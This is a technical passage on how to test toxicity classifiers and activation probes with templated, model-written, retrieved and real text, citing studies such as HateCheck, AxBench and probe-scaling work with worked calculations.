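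The simplest linear probe multiplies each token's representation by a fixed set of weights and averages the results. The averaging explains much of its failure on long prompts. For example, a harmful request might have 500 tokens that score 5 each, surrounded by code with 899,500 tokens that score −1 each. The request alone would score 5, but the whole prompt would score (2,500 − 899,500)/900,000, or about −1.

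Taking the highest moving average instead finds the request, but it also flags many harmless long prompts. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, did better once they used the highest score within a short window. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. The failure therefore came largely from how the probe combined the tokens and what it was trained on, and the researchers could fix most of it.

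A toxicity CAV uses the vector of a single marker, so the same arithmetic doesn't apply. But that vector depends on the whole text, so a direction found from three-word sentences may not fit a 300-word comment.

Extra text can affect ordinary classifiers as well. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a hate-speech classifier that received each post with background information written by a language model. It missed 158 hateful posts (3.6% of the test set) that the version without background caught. Many of these posts were short and explicit, such as "Fight me, communists", and had a long explanation attached. The background also caused 187 new false alarms.

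### Is the form unfamiliar, or is the weakness real?

When a classifier does badly on generated sentences, a tester can check whether a little more training fixes the problem. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, further train an already trained model on a small number of labelled examples from a challenge set, then test it on other examples from the same set and on ordinary data.

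If the model now does well on both the challenge set and ordinary data, the original training data probably lacked examples like those in the challenge set, and the model could easily learn to handle them. If neither result changes, the weakness is in the model itself. If performance on ordinary data falls, the challenge set conflicts with that data, perhaps because its labels follow a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere.

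Liu and colleagues tried this on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. One challenge set added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to sentences, which had confused the models. Training on 100 of these examples closed more than 90% of the performance gap for one model without harming its performance on ordinary data. Training on misspelled examples did little to help. On a set meant to test numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap but made the model worse on ordinary data. The model had probably learned a shortcut, since three simple rules get more than 80% of that set right.

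The method needs labelled examples in reasonably balanced numbers, so a tester can't apply it directly to unlabelled sentences such as "They are terrible." The tester can instead train the classifier further on labelled sentences of a similar form, such as those in HateCheck, and then repeat the unlabelled test with new words. If the classifier no longer reacts to neutral words in the frame, and its accuracy on real comments stays the same, the unfamiliar form probably caused the earlier reaction. The original classifier still has the fault, which matters if users write such sentences.

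Training a classifier on a test suite can also make it learn patterns specific to that suite. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained classifiers on tweets and then on part of HateCheck. Accuracy rose on HateCheck sentences about groups left out of the second round of training, but the F1 score on real tweets fell. For one tweet that asked for a scholarship and was written mostly with spaces between the letters, the predicted probability of being non-hateful fell from 98% to 1%, perhaps because all the HateCheck sentences with spaces between letters are hateful.

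A cheaper check is to measure how far the generated sentences are from natural text inside the network:

Relative distance = (average distance from a generated sentence to the nearest real comment) / (average distance from a real comment to the nearest other real comment)

If the two averages are 12 and 4, the relative distance is 3, and the generated sentences are in a part of the space where real comments are rare. If very short real comments also have a ratio close to 3, shortness explains most of the difference. A large distance is only a warning, because the sentences may differ from real comments in ways that don't affect the label. Training a classifier to tell generated from real text is less useful than measuring distance, because the classifier can succeed by recognising the template's wording.

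Nejadgholi and colleagues developed a related measure that could show whether generated examples cover only explicit abuse. They form CAVs from two explicit tweets and one new text, then calculate the TCAV score. The score stays close to 1 if the new text is also explicit, and tends to drop if its abuse is implicit. The classifiers' confidence did not distinguish explicit from implicit abuse.

### Repeating the test on a small natural sample

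The most direct check is to repeat the measurement on real text. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, did this for bias towards politicians, parties, companies and news sources. They measured how a model's answers changed when only the name in a sentence changed, first in generated sentences and then in four collections of 383 to 1,200 real texts each. The correlations between bias scores from generated and real text ranged from 0.74 to 0.98.

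This is good evidence that generated text can reproduce a pattern found in real text. But a language model wrote the generated sentences in a journalistic style on many topics, so they were much closer to real sentences than "They are [WORD]." is. Elbouanani and colleagues also had a language model rewrite real sentences that contained clues to the person or company. Their method puts the scores for each sentence on a common scale before averaging, so the high correlations show that the same names scored high or low in both kinds of text, but don't show whether the effects were equally large. They say their scores remain sensitive to phrasing and may not hold for whole articles.

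A tester of a toxicity classifier could take a few hundred real comments, replace a negative word in each with a neutral one that fits, and record the change in the logit. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 200 comments has a standard error of 1/√200, or about 0.07, which is precise enough to confirm or rule out an effect of 0.5. The comparison needs no labels, but someone should read the edited comments to check that they still make sense. Implicitly negative comments need a separate sample, because they may have no negative word to replace.

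Avoiding labels is an advantage of generated text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tests how spelling errors and other noise change the verdicts of language models that judge texts. The researchers used model-written passages because real posts rarely have reliable labels, and they couldn't have distinguished a labelling error from the change in verdict they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that the noise in their passages differs from the noise in real writing.

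### When the gap is harmless

Differences from natural text matter little if the goal is only to find out whether a classifier's output depends on a particular word. If replacing "straight" with "gay" in a harmless sentence sharply raises its toxicity score, the output depends on that word in at least one sentence, whether or not the sentence is typical. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* accordingly calls the Equity Evaluation Corpus a "bias stress test rather than a demographic mirror".

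Finding no effect is much weaker evidence than finding one. For example, the simple hiring test found almost no bias in models that showed bias when the prompt described an employer.

The average size of an effect in use also depends on how common the affected texts are. Suppose a classifier raises the score of comments about a group by 0.30 if they are very short and by 0.02 otherwise. If 2% of these comments are very short, the average increase is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.026. A template test would give 0.30, which is correct for very short comments but more than ten times too high for the site as a whole. The template test would be realistic for a classifier that only checks short sentences generated by a program from fixed frames.

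Within one model, the ranking of groups has been fairly similar in generated and natural text. Borkan and colleagues found the same worst-affected groups in both, and Elbouanani and colleagues found a similar order of names. Rankings of different models may be less reliable. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) measured gender bias in seven models with short tests such as "[OCCUPATION] is", and then with bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. Among three sizes of the model Llama 2, the medium one was the least biased on all three measures in the short tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of measure and realistic task, fewer than the three expected from picking a model at random.

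Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so no single task could replace the short tests. Lum and colleagues studied text generation, and classifiers may be more consistent. But Nejadgholi and colleagues, who compared three classifiers in 2023, did not repeat the comparison with natural examples of the same concept, so it isn't clear whether the classifiers would rank the same way.

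## Do language models write better concept examples than templates?

A language model can write concept examples that are longer, more varied and closer to natural text than those made from a template such as "They are [WORD]." But the tester has less control over them and has to check whether each one shows the concept. Which method is better depends on what the tester wants to find out.

### Early comparisons with templates

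Kocielnik, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023), in *BiasTestGPT*, asked ChatGPT for sentences containing two given terms, such as "he" and "science". ChatGPT included both terms only 62.9% of the time. When it failed, it had usually used a variant of a requested word. The researchers kept the sentences that contained both terms, then had ChatGPT swap the group term to make the other sentence in each pair. This produced 7,236 sentences for testing 17 social biases.

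The language model's sentences averaged 15.9 words, compared with 3.5 for hand-made templates. Samples of 200 sentences contained about 1,103 different tokens, compared with 262 for the templates. An automatic tool rated 61.6% of the language model's sentences as positive, compared with 37.8% of the template sentences. This slant could spoil a test of negative sentiment, because the language model might soften sentences that are supposed to be negative.

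Kocielnik and colleagues used both template and generated sentences to measure how often ten language models assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. The two sets of results correlated at only 0.39 across biases and 0.45 across models, so the source of the sentences affected which biases and models looked worst. The generated sentences gave estimates 3.1% higher on average. The researchers count this as better detection, but nobody knows the true level of bias, so the higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. When they read 1,500 of the generated sentences, they found that 6.9% used a term in the wrong sense, such as "drama" for something other than the art form. In another 5.0%, the group and the attribute had no meaningful connection.

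*GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write new test cases for 24 of the behaviours covered by HateCheck, whose own cases come mostly from templates. A second model, which classifies whether one statement follows from another, checked each new case. Harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", passed only if the model detected a negation and then, after a program deleted the negating word, classified the remaining text as hateful. Of 5,874 candidates, 4,731 passed their checks.

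Compared with its results on the HateCheck cases, HateBERT, a hate-speech detector, was less accurate on the model-written cases for 10 of the 13 kinds of hateful text but more accurate for 7 of the 11 kinds of harmless text. Many of the hateful sentences it missed, such as "disabled people are never capable of achieving success", contained no slur or swear word.

| Text | HateBERT's average score, HateCheck | HateBERT's average score, model-written |
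|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Harmless | 0.633 | 0.356 |

HateBERT gave the HateCheck sentences higher scores regardless of their label. A tester who used only those sentences would have overestimated both how often HateBERT raises false alarms and how well it catches abuse. The two sets also differ in content, so the form of the sentences may explain only part of the difference in scores.

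Jin and colleagues also argue that their sentences are more natural, because GPT-2 predicted them better than HateCheck's. That is weak evidence, since language models tend to predict each other's text well.

### The newer recipe

In May 2026, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, described a more careful procedure, which they used for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy:

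1. **Define the concept.** The researchers drafted a definition, had a language model write examples without seeing it, and labelled those examples themselves. If their labels relied on something missing from the definition, they added it.
2. **Collect sentence structures.** They took 30,000 passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books.
3. **Write pairs.** For each passage, GPT-4o wrote one text with the concept and one without it, both imitating the passage's structure. The setting changed every five examples, for instance from the workplace to sports or politics.
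4. **Relabel.** A separate prompt asked GPT-4o whether each text implied the concept. The researchers refined this prompt until its answers were more than 90% accurate on at least 360 texts that people had labelled.
5. **Filter.** They kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, and removed pairs that named the concept with words like "ambitious" or "aspire".

Each concept ended up with between 8,296 and 15,350 examples. Some express the concept without using any word a lexicon would list for it. In one example of envy, the narrator scrolls through someone's flawless selfies, closes the laptop and suppresses a sigh.

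Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had automated a simpler version for sets of 500 concepts. GPT-4o mini first classifies each concept as ordinary text, code or mathematics. It then answers 72 instructions of that type, working the concept into each answer. For the 72 examples without the concept, the language model under test answers unrelated instructions in its usual way. The 144 examples for each concept cost less than one cent in total.

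The evaluation set also contains hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For the concept of rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. A detector that reacts to the word "bank" in any sense would misclassify it. Wu and colleagues left hard negatives out of the training set, so their detectors are trained on easier contrasts than those in the test.

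### What else differs between the two sets?

With a template, the tester knows that "They are terrible." and "They are average." differ by one word. Abdelwahab and colleagues give this pair for ambition:

- With the concept: "I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently.
- Without it: "I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty.

These sentences also differ in the speaker's name and gender, the verb, and whether they mention a number and a date. If such a difference recurs in many pairs, it becomes part of the concept's direction, and the tester may never notice.

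Probes can often detect a concept from vocabulary alone. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the vectors that Llama-3-8B assigns to individual words before processing their context. A linear probe on these averages detected ambition with 87% accuracy, even though the filter had removed "ambition" and closely related words. A probe on the last layer reached 92%. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to about 50%, which they take as evidence that the probes detect something the network has encoded. But shuffling also breaks the link between vocabulary and labels, so this control can't rule out that the probes rely on telltale words.

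Wu and colleagues found something similar using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three texts with the concept score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The text with the concept scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

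A classifier that only counted words had an average AUROC of 0.914 on AxBench, close to the 0.942 for a classifier that used the difference between average activations inside the network. Wu and colleagues say that the word counter relies on statistical biases in model-written text. Word counting can also work for some concepts without such biases, since almost any text about the Golden Gate Bridge will contain the word "bridge".

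The AxBench training data has another possible giveaway. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples with the concept, while the tested model wrote those without it. A direction that separates the two sets could partly reflect the two models' writing styles. Having the same model write both sets would avoid this.

A tester can use a word counter as a quick check. If it separates the two sets well, the tester should look at the words it relies on most. Words that express the concept are harmless, but if "Jake" and "followers" rank high, the examples need more variety.

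### Checking that the concept is there

A model-written sentence about envy has no human rating, unlike a template filled from a rated word list, so someone has to label it. They only need to label whether the concept is present, not whether the text is toxic, but this still takes work and the label can be wrong.

In the study by Abdelwahab and colleagues, the relabelling prompt was 98% accurate for ambition, 93% for envy, and 92% for both investigation and democracy. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers had refined the prompt on the same examples. They had also dropped 37 of 397 texts for ambition and 29 of 500 for envy because their four annotators were unsure or too divided. Only one person labelled the examples for investigation and democracy.

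Keeping only pairs whose two texts receive opposite labels removes many of the remaining errors. Suppose the prompt mislabels 8% of texts at random, and in 10% of pairs both texts show the concept or neither does. About 78% of the pairs pass the filter, and only about 1.7% of their labels are wrong. Real errors are unlikely to be this random, because GPT-4o both wrote and labelled the texts. If it tends to confuse admiration with envy, it can make the same mistake at both steps.

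Checking the examples is harder when the concept is subtle. Jin and colleagues had people review their cases about trans people and those that targeted no protected group. After filtering, 92.7% were hateful or harmless as intended, but an expert found that only 88.6% tested the intended behaviour. Crowd workers had trouble judging whether a case tested that behaviour, and all three agreed only 49.3% of the time. One case in the finished set calls for the eradication of all heterosexuals but is labelled "non-hateful", because GPT-3.5 wrote it as an example of abuse against an unprotected group.

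GPT-3.5 also did badly with reclaimed slurs and with harmless words that look like slurs. Jin and colleagues suggest that people may have to write these examples.

### Generated examples against real ones

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, October 2026) compared generated and real training examples for linear probes. The probes used the internal representations of a language model, mainly Gemma-3-27B, to detect three concepts in conversations: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each of the 14 evaluation sets contained a different kind of conversation, such as medical transcripts or replies that refuse a harmless request. Four other language models wrote the generated examples.

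For each kind, Checkervarty fitted a curve of the probe's AUROC against the number of training examples and estimated the level where it flattens out. With real examples of the matching kind, the typical level was 0.99 to 1.00 for all three concepts. With generated examples, it was 0.96 for harmful replies, 0.95 for high-stakes situations and 0.84 for instruction following.

Generating more examples of the same kind did not close the gap for instruction following. Better prompts helped much more, raising the level by up to 0.23 when a language model wrote them after seeing real samples. A tester with a few real texts may therefore gain more by using them to improve the prompt than by generating hundreds of extra examples.

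The average AUROC for instruction following also depended on which model wrote the examples. With 590 examples from a detailed prompt, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.93.

Some of the "real" data is partly artificial, because Checkervarty built many of the conversations by adding stock refusals or replies that a language model had altered. The real training examples also came from the same process as the evaluation sets, so probes trained on them could learn the quirks of that process. Some of these probes' advantage may come from this match rather than from the text being natural.

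### How many kinds of example?

The fitted curve for the AUROC after n training examples is

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where L is the starting level, U is the final level and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The number m is the half-gain size, the number of examples that gives half the total improvement. When n = m, the fraction equals half of U − L.

For examples of the matching kind, the typical half-gain size (m) was between 7 and 17 for every concept, whether the examples were real or generated. A probe needs more examples than this to get most of the improvement. If m is 10 and k is 1, it needs 90 examples to get 90% of the improvement.

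The concepts differed much more when the training set mixed several kinds of examples. The table's last column shows how much of the mixed set's improvement remained after Checkervarty removed the examples of the matching kind.

| Concept | Examples | Half-gain size, matching kind | Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Improvement without the matching kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | Generated | 7 | 8 | 95% |
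| High-stakes situation | Real | 12 | 16 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | Generated | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Harmful reply | Real | 9 | 20 | 76% |
| Follows the instruction | Generated | 11 | 117 | 67% |
| Follows the instruction | Real | 17 | 75 | 51% |

A probe that has learned to recognise high-stakes situations in some kinds of conversation can recognise them in others, so the kinds are nearly interchangeable. This does not hold for instruction following, where a probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals did little better than guessing on the other kinds of failure, such as replies that contradict a document the user supplied. The tester therefore needs enough examples of every kind of failure.

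Checkervarty offers a way to estimate this in advance. The tester trains a probe on one kind and measures its average AUROC, T, on the others. With K kinds, the half-gain size of the mixed set is roughly the half-gain size for one kind multiplied by

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The multiplier ranges from 1 when T is 1, where any kind will do, to K, the number of kinds, when T is 0.5, where no kind helps with another. Instruction following has six kinds and a T of 0.59 on real examples, which gives an estimated multiplier of 5.1. The measured multiplier was 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 kinds with real examples, but for only 8 of 13 with generated ones.

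T was higher on generated examples than on real ones for all three concepts, so generated text made the kinds look more interchangeable than they were. This may be because texts by the same model share telltale features that help a probe on every kind, even if it hasn't learned the concept.

The same check would suit the word lists in the toxicity studies, which mix feelings ("furious"), judgments ("vile") and mistreatment ("oppressed"). If a probe trained on sentences about feelings can't detect sentences that express judgments, the tester shouldn't combine the two kinds into one direction.

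It may also matter which model wrote the text. Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, which uses "off-policy" for text that the tested model did not write. According to Checkervarty, they found that the effect of the generation method varies greatly with the behaviour the probe should detect, and is greatest for behaviours defined by a reply's intent rather than its wording. They also concluded that a probe may need much more diverse training data to work in a new domain. The issue is most relevant to probes that monitor a language model's own replies, whereas a toxicity classifier normally reads text that someone else wrote.

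All this evidence about probes concerns detection, but the best detector doesn't always give the best direction, as Pahde and colleagues found in image networks. On AxBench, trained linear probes and differences of averages detected concepts almost equally well (0.940 and 0.942). Wu and colleagues then added each direction to the model's representations as it wrote, and scored its answers from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept while staying fluent and relevant. The probes' directions scored 0.098 on average, and the differences of averages scored 0.239.

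### Retrieved sentences and single words

Testers can also find sentences that people have already written about the concept. *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) does this with knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and the relations between them. It mainly uses WordNet and Wikidata. Wikidata has separate entries for apple the fruit and Apple the company, so the tester can choose the intended meaning.

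A program then takes sentences of 50 to 500 characters from the matching Wikipedia article. If there are too few, it adds sentences from articles on narrower concepts. Random sentences from other articles form the comparison set.

Tětková and colleagues tested how stable the resulting CAVs are by drawing the comparison set ten times and measuring the cosine similarity between the CAVs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The averages for three concepts ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 in RoBERTa and from 0.59 to 0.76 in BERT.

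Changing the source of the concept examples had a much larger effect, at least for images. Two reasonable collections of cat pictures can give quite different directions for "cat". When one CAV was made from Wikimedia pictures and another for the same concept from a standard labelled collection, their similarity was only 0.15 to 0.35 in one network, and 0.2 to 0.5 after further training.

Retrieval works best for topics such as sport or fruit, though a sentence from an encyclopedia article on apples may be about something else, such as a place where they grow. Retrieval works poorly for negative sentiment, because an article about anger describes the emotion in a neutral tone.

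At the other extreme, a single word can stand for a concept. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, use this method for concrete nouns such as "Dust" and "Satellites", with a word list from earlier work at Anthropic. They put the noun into a fixed prompt, record the network's representation, and subtract the average for 50 other words:

v = r(noun) − average of r(50 baseline words)

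This is close to subtracting neutral sentences in the same frame. But with only one noun, nothing averages out the peculiarities of the word, so the vector for "Dust" could reflect its spelling or its use as a verb as well as the substance.

A noun list is less useful for abstract concepts. For "betrayal", Hahami and colleagues used 20 model-written sentences that show betrayal and 20 that show a contrasting concept. If the contrast is loyalty, a positive slope could mean that the output depends on betrayal, on the absence of loyalty, or on both. Neutral sentences would help distinguish these possibilities.

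### Choosing a source

| What the tester wants to know | Best source of examples | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does a particular word or group name change the score? | Templates with one slot changed | Neutral words in the same frame, and several frames |
| Does the classifier recognise a concept when no listed word appears? | Model-written pairs | A hand-read sample, and the words that separate the two sets |
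| Does the network represent a topic, such as sport? | Sentences retrieved through a knowledge graph | A second source of text |
| How does the classifier treat the concept on a particular website? | Comments from that website | Whether the sample includes all the common kinds |

A tester can also combine the control of a template with the variety of model-written text. The language model writes many different sentences that contain "terrible", and a program replaces that word with a neutral one of the same part of speech. Each pair then differs by one known word, but the tester has hundreds of frames instead of one. A program should make the replacement because a language model might change other words too. As with swapping words in real comments, someone has to read a sample, and the method can't produce examples like the one with the selfies.
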